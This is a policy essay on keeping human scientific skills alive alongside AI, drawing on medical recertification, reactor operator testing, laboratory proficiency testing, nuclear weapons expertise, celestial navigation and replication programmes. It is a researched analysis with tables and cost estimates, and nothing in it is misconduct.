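Periodic competence checks would test qualified scientists at intervals throughout their careers. Supervisors already check students' competence informally, for example by asking them to justify a choice of test, but this usually stops when the student qualifies. After that, a scientist may never again have to show what they can do alone. In the United States, many doctors and all nuclear reactor operators already face periodic checks, as do clinical laboratories.

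A system of periodic tests needs a standard, an interval between tests, a test, a consequence for failing and a way to requalify afterwards. Few busy people will take the test if failing has no consequence. A profession that doesn't let people requalify will lose members who needed only some retraining.

### Recertifying American internists

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), a private non-profit, certifies internists, who treat adults mostly without surgery. Until 1990, doctors who passed its exam stayed certified for life. ABIM offered voluntary retesting, but participation fell. Kempen (2013), an opponent of compulsory retesting, reports in *Maintenance of Certification* that 3,355 doctors took part in 1974, 2,240 in 1977, 1,947 in 1980 and 1,403 in 1986.

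In 1990 the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) began issuing certificates that expire after ten years. Doctors who already had lifetime certificates kept them, and ABIM expected them to recertify voluntarily once recertification became normal. Fewer than 1% did, according to Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*. They also looked up 161 leaders of the profession with lifetime certificates, including members of ABIM's board and of its task force on recertification. Only 15 had recertified in internal medicine.

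Doctors can legally practise without the certificate, but many hospitals and insurers require it, so doctors who lose it can lose their jobs. Those who fail the exam can retake it. *Medical specialty certification in the United States* (Fisher and Schloss, 2016) puts the first-attempt failure rate at 13.2% over about 15 years.

Buscemi and colleagues note that about three-quarters of doctors did nothing towards recertification until the ninth year of the ten-year cycle. Critics cited by Peri and Eisenberg (2025), in *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, say the exam encourages "binge studying". Skills can decline within months, so a pass in year ten is weak evidence of competence in year five.

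*A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program* (Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi, 2015) estimated that the 2015 requirements would cost the average doctor $23,607 over ten years. That average covers everyone the board certifies, including specialists such as cardiologists, though Fisher and Schloss quote it for general internists. The average for general internists is $16,725. The board's fees account for only 10% of the $23,607, and the rest is the value of doctors' time. The estimate assumes 14 hours in an ordinary year and 42 in an exam year, or 168 hours per decade, which is about two working days a year. Nobody had measured the time precisely, so the estimate is rough.

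In 2014 ABIM began requiring doctors to earn 100 points from courses and similar activities every five years, twice the previous rate. Its website would list lifetime certificate holders who did not take part as "not meeting MOC requirements" (maintenance of certification). *Board Certification* (Gilman, Miller and Goldstein, 2017) describes the reaction as an "open revolt". Nearly 23,000 doctors signed a petition, and some founded a rival board. In February 2015 ABIM suspended several requirements and apologised, but it kept the higher fees.

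Fisher and Schloss, who want to abolish the system, also criticise ABIM's finances. They report that 98% of its revenue comes from testing fees and that its foundation bought a $2.3 million luxury condominium. An organisation that depends on testing fees has a financial reason to test people often, and a body that certified scientists could have the same conflict of interest.

### Whether retesting improves care

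Doctors who choose to recertify may be more motivated than those who don't, so simply comparing the two groups proves little. The switch in 1990 allowed a better comparison. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014), led by ABIM's Bradley Gray, compared 956 general internists who had certified in 1991, and so had to recertify by 2001, with 974 who had certified in 1989 and never had to. Both groups treated similar patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65.

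Hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented rose from 37.9 to 61.8 a year per thousand patients of doctors who had to recertify, and from 37.0 to 61.4 per thousand patients of the other doctors. After adjustment, the two increases differed by 0.1 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.9). The requirement is therefore unlikely to have reduced these admissions by more than about 3%.

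Spending per patient grew by $167 a year less among doctors who had to recertify. Each of these doctors had about 88 patients in the study, so if recertification caused the difference, it saved around $14,700 per doctor a year. Sandhu and colleagues calculated that the 2015 programme would need to save $2,692 per doctor a year to pay for itself, and a saving of this size would be about five times that amount. But lower spending doesn't necessarily mean better care, and the admissions figures show no improvement in care.

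In *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, also published in 2014, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues compared 71 internists who had time-limited certificates with 34 who had lifetime ones, at four hospitals for military veterans. The two groups did equally well on ten measures of care, such as controlling blood pressure. With so few doctors, some estimates are imprecise. The odds ratio for prescribing aspirin after a heart attack was 0.98, with a confidence interval of 0.58 to 1.68. Hayes and colleagues adjusted for years since certification, which is hard to do well when nearly everyone in one group qualified before everyone in the other.

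In discussing recertification, Peri and Eisenberg cite a review in which 16 of 33 results favoured certification, 14 showed no difference and 3 went the other way. However, the review dates from 2002, and it compared certified doctors with uncertified ones, so it is not evidence about retesting the same doctor. *Does specialty board certification influence clinical outcomes?*, a critique of the review, finds no credible link even between certification and better care.

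Measuring the work directly may achieve more than periodic tests. In 2002 the main US hospital accreditor introduced standard measures of care. Buscemi and colleagues describe a study in which the share of heart attack patients who got aspirin on arrival rose from 78% to 93% over eight quarters, and the improvement came from the hospitals that had started lowest. Aspirin use may have been rising anyway, but no study of recertification has found a change of similar size.

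### The newer quarterly questions

Since 2022, internists have been able to take ABIM's Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment instead of the ten-year exam. They answer 30 questions online each quarter and see the correct answer, an explanation and references after each one. ABIM's *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment* requires them to open at least 500 of the 600 questions over five years, after which they pass or fail. More than 92,000 doctors take part. ABIM's *News and Notes* of August 2026 reports that 85% of those due for assessment this year chose it over the exam.

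This format has several features that psychologists recommend, such as spacing and repeated testing. For *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning*, Gray, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,015 endocrinologists, who treat hormone disorders. 95% said they had learned something from the questions, and about half said they had changed their patients' care or planned to. Among doctors in the bottom quarter of scores, 77% said their progress report had motivated them to study, compared with 60% in the top quarter. These results are self-reported, and six of the seven researchers work for ABIM.

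Doctors who score higher on the assessment seem to give better care. ABIM (2025) reports a study of more than 4,000 hospital doctors in which patients of the top-scoring quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of the bottom quarter, a difference of about 4 deaths per thousand. ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) reports that 28.6% of the top scorers' patients received tests or treatments of little value, compared with 31% of the bottom scorers' patients.

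Neither finding shows that being tested makes doctors better, since a test can measure competence well without maintaining it. The deaths in the hospital study occurred in the two years before the doctors started answering questions, so answering them could not have affected those deaths.

Periodic tests are useful simply as measurements if supervisors can't judge competence by other means. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (2024) followed newly trained hospital doctors. Those with top exam scores had 8% fewer patient deaths within a week than those with bottom scores, while ratings from their training programmes showed no clear relationship with deaths. A laboratory head may likewise be wrong to feel sure that everyone in the group can still analyse data by hand.

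The quarterly questions don't measure unassisted skill. ABIM's *Code of Conduct* lets doctors use written resources as they would in daily practice, and Gray and colleagues note that these include AI tools. A doctor can apparently ask an AI about the medical point behind a question, but ABIM forbids pasting in the whole question, mainly to keep its questions secret. *Protecting the Validity of Assessment* (McDonald, 2026) reports that ABIM has suspended a small number of doctors for breaking such rules and sent a few back to a supervised exam. Gray and colleagues concede that people may do well in an open-resource format without learning the material.

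Most internists due for assessment have therefore chosen a test that couldn't detect deskilling. That test may still suit medicine, where the aim is good care by whatever means. A competence check for scientists would have to exclude AI tools for at least part of the test.

### Reactor operators

Nuclear plants test what people can do as well as what they know. Section 55.59 of the US nuclear regulations (eCFR) requires every licensed operator to pass a written exam in each training cycle of up to 24 months and a practical test every year. Their training must include annual practice in starting up the reactor, shutting it down and responding to a loss of coolant, and practice every two years in handling rarer problems, such as the failure of an automatic control system. They can practise on a simulator that behaves like their own plant.

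Operators also have to keep working in the control room. Those who work fewer than seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can run the reactor again. If an operator fails a test, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can require extra training, and proof of it, before the operator returns to duty.

Each plant writes and runs its own tests, and the NRC inspects them. According to the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), inspectors should consider looking more closely at the training if half or more of the operators fail. If the NRC loses confidence in a plant's tests, it can give its own. Inspectors spend about 80 hours a year on a typical site, including time watching operators at work. The NRC used to examine every operator itself once in each six-year licence,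 but it proposed ending this in 1993 and did so the next year (Federal Register, 1994).

The practical test comes much closer to measuring unassisted skill than ABIM's questions do. But like pilots' checks, it draws on a list of events that operators know in advance. Serious reactor accidents are also too rare for anyone to measure how many the testing prevents.

### Laboratories that analyse samples of known content

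In proficiency testing, an organiser sends clinical laboratories samples whose contents the organiser already knows, and each laboratory reports what it finds. The Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) traces the system to a 1988 law and to rules issued in 1992. For bacteriology, the regulations in the eCFR require at least three rounds a year with at least five samples in each.

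A score below 80% is unsatisfactory, and the laboratory has to correct the problem and document what it did. Failing two rounds in a row, or two out of three, can lead to sanctions. According to *Mandatory Citations*, a summary by the accreditation body ACHC, regulators may order training or technical help instead of sanctions, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory has a poor record or it can't show that it has addressed the problem. A suspension from a type of testing lasts at least six months.

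Waiting for a second failure makes the system much fairer. Suppose a laboratory gets each sample right with probability p, and needs four out of five to pass. Its chance of passing a round is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

If f is the chance of failing a round, the chance of failing at least two out of three is

3f²(1 − f) + f³

| Share of samples the laboratory usually gets right | Chance of failing one round | Chance of failing at least two of three |
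|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 80% | 26% | 17% |
| 70% | 47% | 46% |
| 60% | 66% | 74% |

A rule that punished a single failure would penalize one good laboratory in twelve on each test. Requiring two failures would spare nearly all good laboratories and, within a year, still catch almost half of the laboratories that get only 70% right. These figures treat answers as simply right or wrong, and real scoring is more complicated. The same arithmetic applies to scientists, so one short test is too unreliable to justify a serious penalty.

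Proficiency testing measures a laboratory's output, whatever tools produced it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *42 C.F.R. Subpart H—Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories Performing Nonwaived Testing* requires a laboratory to test only the main method it uses for patients. If that method is an automated analyser, a pass shows that the analyser works and that the staff can run it, but not that they could perform the test without it.

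The table compares the three systems.

| | Internists | Reactor operators | Laboratories (bacteriology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Written questions | Written exam and practical test | Samples of known content |
| Interval | Ten years, or every quarter with a decision after five years | Up to two years for the exam, one for the practical test | Three or more rounds a year |
| Standard | A national pass mark | A pass in both parts | 80% in each round |
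| Consequence | Loss of the certificate | Possible removal from duty | Required correction, then possible suspension |
| Way back | Another exam | Extra training | Training or technical help |
| Automation | AI tools allowed for the quarterly questions | Some tasks use manual control | The laboratory's usual machines |

### What would carry over to science

Scientists have no licence that a regulator could withdraw, and existing credentials are voluntary. Britain's Science Council awards the title of Chartered Scientist, and the American Statistical Association accredits statisticians. Both rely mainly on qualifications and professional experience, and neither credential shows whether someone can still analyse data without AI. Heidari and Mohseni propose checking whether researchers can answer for their work unaided. This is closer to a periodic test of competence, but it would need a standard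 and a set interval between checks.

A certificate could matter in science even though scientists don't need a licence. ABIM's certificate isn't a licence either, but it matters because hospitals and insurers ask for it. Research institutes, funders and journals could likewise require a scientific certificate for certain roles. If they didn't, few scientists would probably volunteer to be tested, and fewer each time, judging by ABIM's figures from 1974 to 1986.

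Research fields are also narrow. ABIM's *To Share or Not to Share* (2025) mentions that hundreds of doctors write and review the board's exam questions, and a field with sixty specialists can't match that. But a reactor operator's licence covers only one plant, and plants test these small groups by writing their own exams under outside inspection. Some clinical tests are too unusual for any organiser to offer samples, and the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, says laboratories must verify the accuracy of these tests twice a year. Two research groups with the same rare technique could do this by exchanging samples.

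Rapid changes in method are harder to deal with. Operators can practise for the same emergencies for decades, while a laboratory may replace its main method within five years. A test for scientists should therefore focus on skills that outlast particular methods, such as estimating the size of an effect before calculating it or recognising when measurements aren't independent.

The test should also avoid rewarding memory. A scientist who can recite the assumptions of a statistical test may not notice when a data set does not meet them. Letting people use books, manuals and ordinary software while they analyse unfamiliar data would address this, but an analysis that takes half a day yields too few right or wrong answers to judge one person reliably. Short problems yield more answers but require less judgement. A reasonable compromise would be one long problem and about fifteen short ones each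 year, with serious consequences only after repeated failure.

Repeated tests could also provide information that science lacks about which skills fade and how quickly, and therefore how often to test them. *Medical knowledge decline* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used similar data, the initial certification and later recertification scores of physician assistants, to examine whether knowledge declines because people seldom use it.

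### Three versions that could work

The easiest version is to test whole laboratories. An organiser would send several groups the same sample or simulated data set and keep the true answer secret. Each group would analyse it with its usual AI tools and analyse a second one of equal difficulty without them. A group that does well only with AI depends on it, which may be acceptable as long as the group knows this. A laboratory needs only one or two people who can do the work unaided, so not everyone has to keep every skill. But a strong member can hide the weakness of the others, and groups may take more care over a test sample than over their ordinary work.

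Another option is to test only people who sign off on high-stakes results, such as the statistician responsible for a drug trial's main analysis. US law already requires something similar of people who read cervical smears under a microscope. Every year they take a test on ten slides and need 90% to pass. Anyone who fails takes a second test. If they fail that too, they must have further training while someone else rechecks their slides. A statistician who failed twice could likewise keep working, with a colleague countersigning their analyses, until they passed.

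Testing only people in such roles would take far less time. Suppose an institute has 200 scientists, ten of whom sign off on important results, and each test takes about 17 hours a year, as recertification does for doctors. Testing everyone would take 3,400 hours a year, while testing only those ten would take 170. Testing these ten is also easier to justify, because other people rely on them to catch mistakes.

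Journals and funders could also require reviewers to pass a test without AI. Candidates would have a few hours in a supervised room to find what is wrong with an AI-generated analysis, including planted errors. Supervision would be needed because someone working at home could give the analysis to another AI. Recruitment would be difficult, since most reviewers are unpaid and could decline to take the test. The BMJ's reviewers found about a third of the major errors planted for them, which suggests that a demanding standard would exclude many who agreed to take it. The requirement would suit a small paid panel of specialist reviewers better than the general pool. A journal could send the panel only papers whose conclusions depend on an analysis done by AI.

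## Reserve pools of experts

A paid panel of reviewers can exist only while enough people can still analyse data without AI. If ordinary research stops producing such people, an institution could pay for a reserve pool of them. Its members would practise the skill, train successors and step in if the usual method failed.

The American nuclear weapons programme has had to preserve expertise in this way for more than thirty years. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992, but it has kept its warheads, so it still needs people who can judge whether they would work.

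### Knowledge held by a few dozen people

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that expertise in designing nuclear weapons could disappear. The physics is in textbooks and will survive, but they thought that design also depends on tacit knowledge, which exists only in people. If designers retire without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of what they knew.

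MacKenzie's chapter in *Knowing Machines*, the book version of the argument, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. Designers used large simulation programs, but said these left out parts of the physics and only experience taught them which results to trust. A newcomer with the right background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another had tried and failed to put the knowledge into a classified textbook. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary by MacKenzie and Spinardi, puts the number of fully experienced designers at a few dozen at most and shrinking fast.

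The United States had already paused testing for three years from 1958. Interviewees told MacKenzie that people came to trust the computer programs more during the pause, especially as senior colleagues left. After testing resumed, a test showed that designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. Three years is a short time for experienced designers to forget their trade, so the bigger problem was probably that the laboratories had lost some of their most sceptical people and the tests that would have exposed everyone else's mistakes.

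There is reason to discount some of this testimony because, as MacKenzie notes, it came from people who were fighting a test ban and had an interest in stressing their own judgement. The evidence from other countries' programmes is also mixed. Soviet scientists had a spy's detailed description of an American bomb, yet they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans took to make the original. However, they also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument. Losing tacit knowledge seems to make a task slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

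### Remaking Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed to make more of it. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that workers had last made Fogbank in the 1980s and had kept few records. Almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

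NNSA recognised the danger and sensibly planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of trial production, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for trials. NNSA moved the pilot plant's money to other weapons, then restored some of it in 2004. It also put off the substitute, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, although its own review of an earlier warhead had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008.

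Better records might not have been enough. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes a Los Alamos journal article, which reported that staff rebuilt the process from historical records and got a purer product than the original. But one of the old impurities had been essential, so they had to change the process to restore it. The original workers may not have known that the impurity mattered either, but if they had kept making small batches the old way, their product would have continued to work.

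The trouble cost $69 million. GAO breaks this down into $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

Paying a few specialists while production was stopped might not have been much cheaper. If NNSA had kept five of them from 1989, when the last original W76 was completed, until 2000, at a full cost of $300,000 each per year, it would have spent $16.5 million, not counting equipment. That might have saved only part of the $22 million spent on production. The better argument for a pool is that it might have shortened the delay.

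It is uncertain how much the lack of trained staff delayed the programme. A commentary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor planning and management did at least as much harm. The audit supports this view, since the programme's delay almost exactly matches the delay in opening the new plant, which five specialists could not have prevented.

### Practice without nuclear tests

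Weapons designers now learn from simulations and from experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In a subcritical experiment, for example, scientists compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Designers can be proved wrong by such experiments, but not by an archive. The experiments are also expensive. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a July audit, three projects to improve underground experiments in Nevada will cost about $3.3 billion.

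Experience of designing a whole weapon is harder to provide. In the 2000s the laboratories worked on a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, but Congress stopped funding it in 2008 and President Obama cancelled it the next year. Congress created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in a law for the 2016 fiscal year. Under this program, the laboratories exercise every stage of a weapon's life, from first concept to production, and pass the experience on to younger designers. These exercises don't have to end in a deployed weapon. NNSA is now also running five modernisation programmes, which provide plenty of ordinary work. The War Zone reports that one of the warheads, the W93, is set to be the first new design to enter service since 1989.

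Nobody can fully check how well this has worked, because that would require comparing a designer's prediction with an actual explosion. The designers who learned from explosions are also leaving. If full training takes ten years, a designer who started at 25 and finished by 1992 would now be about 69 or older.

NNSA also doesn't know what it would cost to keep the necessary expertise. For its plan covering 2025 to 2045, it ranked 46 investments in scientific facilities by importance and urgency, and asked its contractors how much extra they would need for scientific staff. They estimated $1.2 billion a year, far more than NNSA had expected, and GAO found that the laboratories had interpreted the question differently. NNSA considered the figures unreliable and left them out of the plan. It told GAO that it would analyse staffing needs properly.

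### A backup for satellite navigation

The US Navy has returned to teaching a skill it had let lapse, which is finding a ship's position by using a sextant to measure the height of the sun and stars above the horizon. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching the method in 2006, or in 1998 according to *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (Laursen, 2015). It started again in the summer of 2015 as a precaution against cyber-attacks on electronic systems. In the Navy's announcement, *Charting a New Course*, Arneson (2015) asks readers to imagine a ship thousands of miles from land whose navigation systems all fail.

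The new course lasted three hours. Ryan Rogers, one of the officers in charge of navigation teaching, had studied the stars for two weeks in 2004 before joining a cruiser, where he never needed a sextant. In KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, Rogers says that a skilled navigator can find a ship's position to within 1.5 miles, while GPS is accurate to within feet. An officer with three hours of teaching and no practice will probably do much worse. When Michigan Public (2016) visited a class finishing its first course, the students seemed a little bewildered. They knew that GPS had a backup, but they probably hadn't learned it well enough to rely on it.

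A reserve pool would concentrate training on a few people. The Navy, for example, could thoroughly train two officers on each ship to fix its position by the stars. They would do this on every voyage and compare the result with GPS, which would give them frequent practice and immediate feedback, and their mistakes would harm no one on board. Scientists could practise in the same way by checking their own work against AI tools that are known to be reliable.

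The Navy could easily restart teaching celestial navigation because other people had kept the skill. KSL reports that dealers sell a few thousand sextants a year, mostly to yachtsmen who want a backup. An institution should find out whether hobbyists, teachers or another profession already preserve a skill before paying anyone to preserve it.

### Specialists in obscure species

Taxonomists, who describe and classify species, show how scarce scientific expertise can become. Many groups of insects, worms and fungi have only a few specialists worldwide. Telling two species apart may require dissecting a specimen and comparing it with others in a museum, and people usually learn to do this from a specialist in the group. In 2008 a House of Lords committee warned that taxonomy in Britain was in a poor state and that the study of fungi was close to crisis.

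Photo-recognition software and tests that match short stretches of DNA now handle much routine identification. Both depend on reference collections whose specimens were named by specialists. If a specialist misnames a specimen, every later match to it repeats the mistake, and only another specialist is likely to notice.

The US National Science Foundation tried to rebuild taxonomic expertise from the mid-1990s with a programme called Partnerships for Enhancing Expertise in Taxonomy, which paid established specialists in little-known groups of organisms to train students. But the grants lasted only a few years and couldn't create permanent jobs for the trainees. Universities tend to hire scientists whose papers attract many citations, and descriptions of obscure beetles are rarely cited much. Students can see this before they choose a subject, so money for training alone won't sustain a pool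 of experts.

### How many people a pool needs

The payroll has to cover people in training as well as qualified experts. If a pool needs N qualified experts who each serve L years, it must take in N/L new people a year. With T years of training, the total payroll is

P = N × (1 + T/L)

A pool of twenty experts who each serve ten years needs two new entrants a year. If training takes four years, eight people are in training at any time, which brings the payroll to 28 people. At a full cost of $250,000 each, the pool costs $7 million a year.

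| Pool | Entrants a year | People in training | Total payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 experts, 10 years' service, 4 years' training | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| The same, but experts leave after 5 years | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| The same as the first, but training takes 10 years | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| The same as the first, but a quarter leave as they finish training | 2.7 | 11 | 31 |
| 5 experts, 10 years' service, 4 years' training | 0.5 | 2 | 7 |

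The smallest pool looks cheap, but it is fragile because it takes in one person every two years. Two unexpected resignations would remove 40% of its experts and might leave nobody free to teach.

Cuts take years to reduce the number of experts. If the first pool in the table hires nobody for three years, people already in training keep replacing those who leave, so the number of experts stays at 20 for four years. It then falls by two a year, to 14 in the seventh year, even though hiring resumed in the fourth. A manager who freezes hiring in a quiet period saves money immediately and may have moved on before anyone notices the shortage. NNSA's treatment of the Fogbank pilot plant shows how easily an agency can divert money from preparation to another programme.

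Members also need hard problems. If each of the 20 experts needs a demanding case every two or three months to stay accurate, the pool needs 80 to 120 cases a year. Weapons designers used to get a steady supply from the factories. In the late 1980s, according to MacKenzie, designers at one laboratory received 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system to judge whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. A scientific pool could redo a sample of AI-generated analyses from the raw data, or check disputed findings for journals. Invented cases could fill any gaps, though they rarely contain unexpected errors.

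Part-time members could spend one day a week in the pool and the rest on ordinary research, which would keep them in touch with current methods and give them publications to show a future employer. The 28 people in the first example would then cost about six full salaries. But the trainees would learn more slowly, and busy members would be tempted to skip their pool day.

### Which scientific skills might justify a pool

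A pool makes sense for a skill that takes years to learn, that ordinary work no longer exercises and that people would need sooner than they could relearn it. Writing routine analysis code doesn't qualify, since people could relearn it fairly quickly from manuals and courses. Theoretical physicists will probably keep the ability to derive a formula by hand for as long as universities teach it, so that skill doesn't seem to need a pool either.

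Experts who can identify difficult groups of species are good candidates for a reserve pool, particularly for pests and disease carriers, where a wrong identification could delay the response to an outbreak. So are people who know how a long-running instrument behaves. Climate scientists, for example, compare satellite measurements made decades apart, and someone has to know how each sensor drifted and why earlier teams corrected it as they did. People who can carry out slow, highly accurate laboratory methods are also good candidates. National measurement institutes already maintain some of these methods so that other laboratories can check their faster machines against them, which makes the institutes the closest thing science has to a working reserve pool.

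Heidari and Mohseni's idea of dividing skills among the scientific community comes close to a reserve pool. But no proposal published since 2025 seems to specify how many people should keep a given skill, who would employ them or what they would work on. A research funder could start with one technique by counting the people who can still do it unaided and asking when they expect to retire. If there are six and four plan to retire within five years, a four-year training programme has to start almost at once.

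## Independent teams that try to disprove AI-generated findings

Experts need hard cases to practise their skills on, and AI systems now produce research faster than people can check it. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Farach, 2026) describes teams that tried to write an empirical paper to a deadline with Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. The tools generated material faster than the teams could evaluate it, and members working in private AI sessions lost track of what their colleagues were doing. AI systems will also pursue bad ideas. When *PseudoBench* (2026) tested whether automated research systems resist pseudoscience, every system completed whole pseudoscientific projects within minutes, and refusals were rare.

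Computers can check formal proofs, so teams that try to disprove findings matter most for results that depend on data and experiments. Independent groups have been checking published papers for more than a decade, though most of those papers were written without AI.

### From choosing a finding to publishing a verdict

A team can choose findings at random or pick those that look weakest. Only random choice gives a fair estimate of how many findings are false, but picking weak ones should turn up more errors per check if people can recognise them. The SCORE programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whether people can predict which findings will hold up. Its 865 researchers examined social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026),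 two groups of human forecasters predicted with 76% and 78% accuracy whether a finding would hold up in new data. None of three automated methods was consistently effective, but the programme began in 2019, and today's models may do better.

Next, the team needs the data and code. SCORE could get data for only 24% of 600 papers. Its researchers precisely reproduced 77% of papers when they had both data and code, but 11% when they had to rebuild the data set from public sources. Papers often omit small decisions, such as how to treat missing values or whom to exclude, and *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) attributes many failures to these unstated choices. AI systems can avoid this problem by saving every step they take.

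Reproduction means re-running the original analysis on the original data, while replication means testing the same claim on new data. A successful reproduction shows that the published numbers came from the data and code, but any mistake in the code will reappear, so a team has to read the code as well as run it. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, reported on 110 economics and political science papers in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026). More than 85% of the claims were reproducible. Yet an earlier version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024), reported non-trivial coding errors in about a quarter of the studies.

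The team then runs robustness checks, repeating the analysis with other reasonable choices, such as dropping outliers or defining the outcome differently, to see whether the result holds. In the Institute's checks, 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same direction. When teams redefined the outcome, only 45% did.

Replication is the hardest test. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), SCORE's researchers repeated studies from 164 papers, usually with samples large enough to almost always detect an effect of the original size. About half the papers replicated. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

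| Check | Programme | What held up |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Institute for Replication | More than 85% of claims |
| Reproduction | SCORE | 54% of 143 papers precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness | Institute for Replication | 72% of significant estimates |
| Robustness | SCORE | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion |
| Replication | SCORE | 49% of 164 papers |

The Institute's figures are probably optimistic because it chose journals that require authors to share data and code. SCORE also found that its measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a paper that passes a re-run may still fail with new data.

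A team should decide what counts as failure before it sees the data, because the definition can change the verdict. SCORE's results gave success rates from 29% to 75% under 13 different definitions of successful replication.

Telling a team to disprove findings can bias its work, because a team that gets credit only for failures can keep trying analyses until one fails. The Institute tells its teams that their goal is to test a claim, not to show that it is wrong. An adversarial team could limit this bias by publishing every check it ran, including those the finding passed, along with a reply from the scientist responsible for the original work.

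### What checking costs

Re-running an analysis is cheap. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) cites estimates of $365 per study across ten economics journals and about $750 per article at the American Economic Association.

Looking for errors takes much longer. The Institute's teams spent an average of 13 working days on each paper, though the time varied widely. *PaperRepro* (2026) gives a total of 347 people, or about three per paper. If three people each worked all 13 days at $1,000 a day, one paper would cost $39,000. That is an upper estimate, since members probably didn't all work every day.

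Laboratory experiments take even longer to repeat. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. After eight years and about $2 million, it had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, at a cost of about $40,000 per experiment. None of the papers described its experiments fully enough for the team to repeat them without asking the original researchers for details. For originally positive results, the median effect was 85% smaller in the repeat experiments.

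Some schemes pay people to find errors. ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, pays a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs to examine a paper, plus a bonus that depends on how serious the errors are. Authors must agree to the check, so those with the most to hide can refuse. An institute checking its own AI-generated findings could make the check mandatory.

### Checking papers with and without ChatGPT

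Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, tested whether checkers should use AI themselves. At seven one-day events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Human-only teams could not use AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT freely, and AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were told not to read the paper, data or code themselves.

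Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published paper, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks. An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the paper's claims. The table gives figures from the final version, which appeared in June 2026 and has somewhat different error counts from before.

| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
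|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to do so, if successful | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

ChatGPT made no clear difference to most of what the teams did, but the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. After adjustment for differences between teams and events, the gap was about one major error per team (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). The differences in minor errors could be due to chance.

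People with ChatGPT may have followed its suggestions and looked less closely themselves, but the evidence for this is weak. In the 2025 version, AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT less found more errors. In the final version, these teams found fewer, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The human-only advantage also came mainly from teams using Stata, a statistics program. A few strong teams may account for a good part of the advantage, because the number of major errors found varied so much between teams.

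On average, teams missed about 85% of the known errors in their paper, and the human-only teams did only modestly better. A day is evidently too short for this work, even for people who know how to do it.

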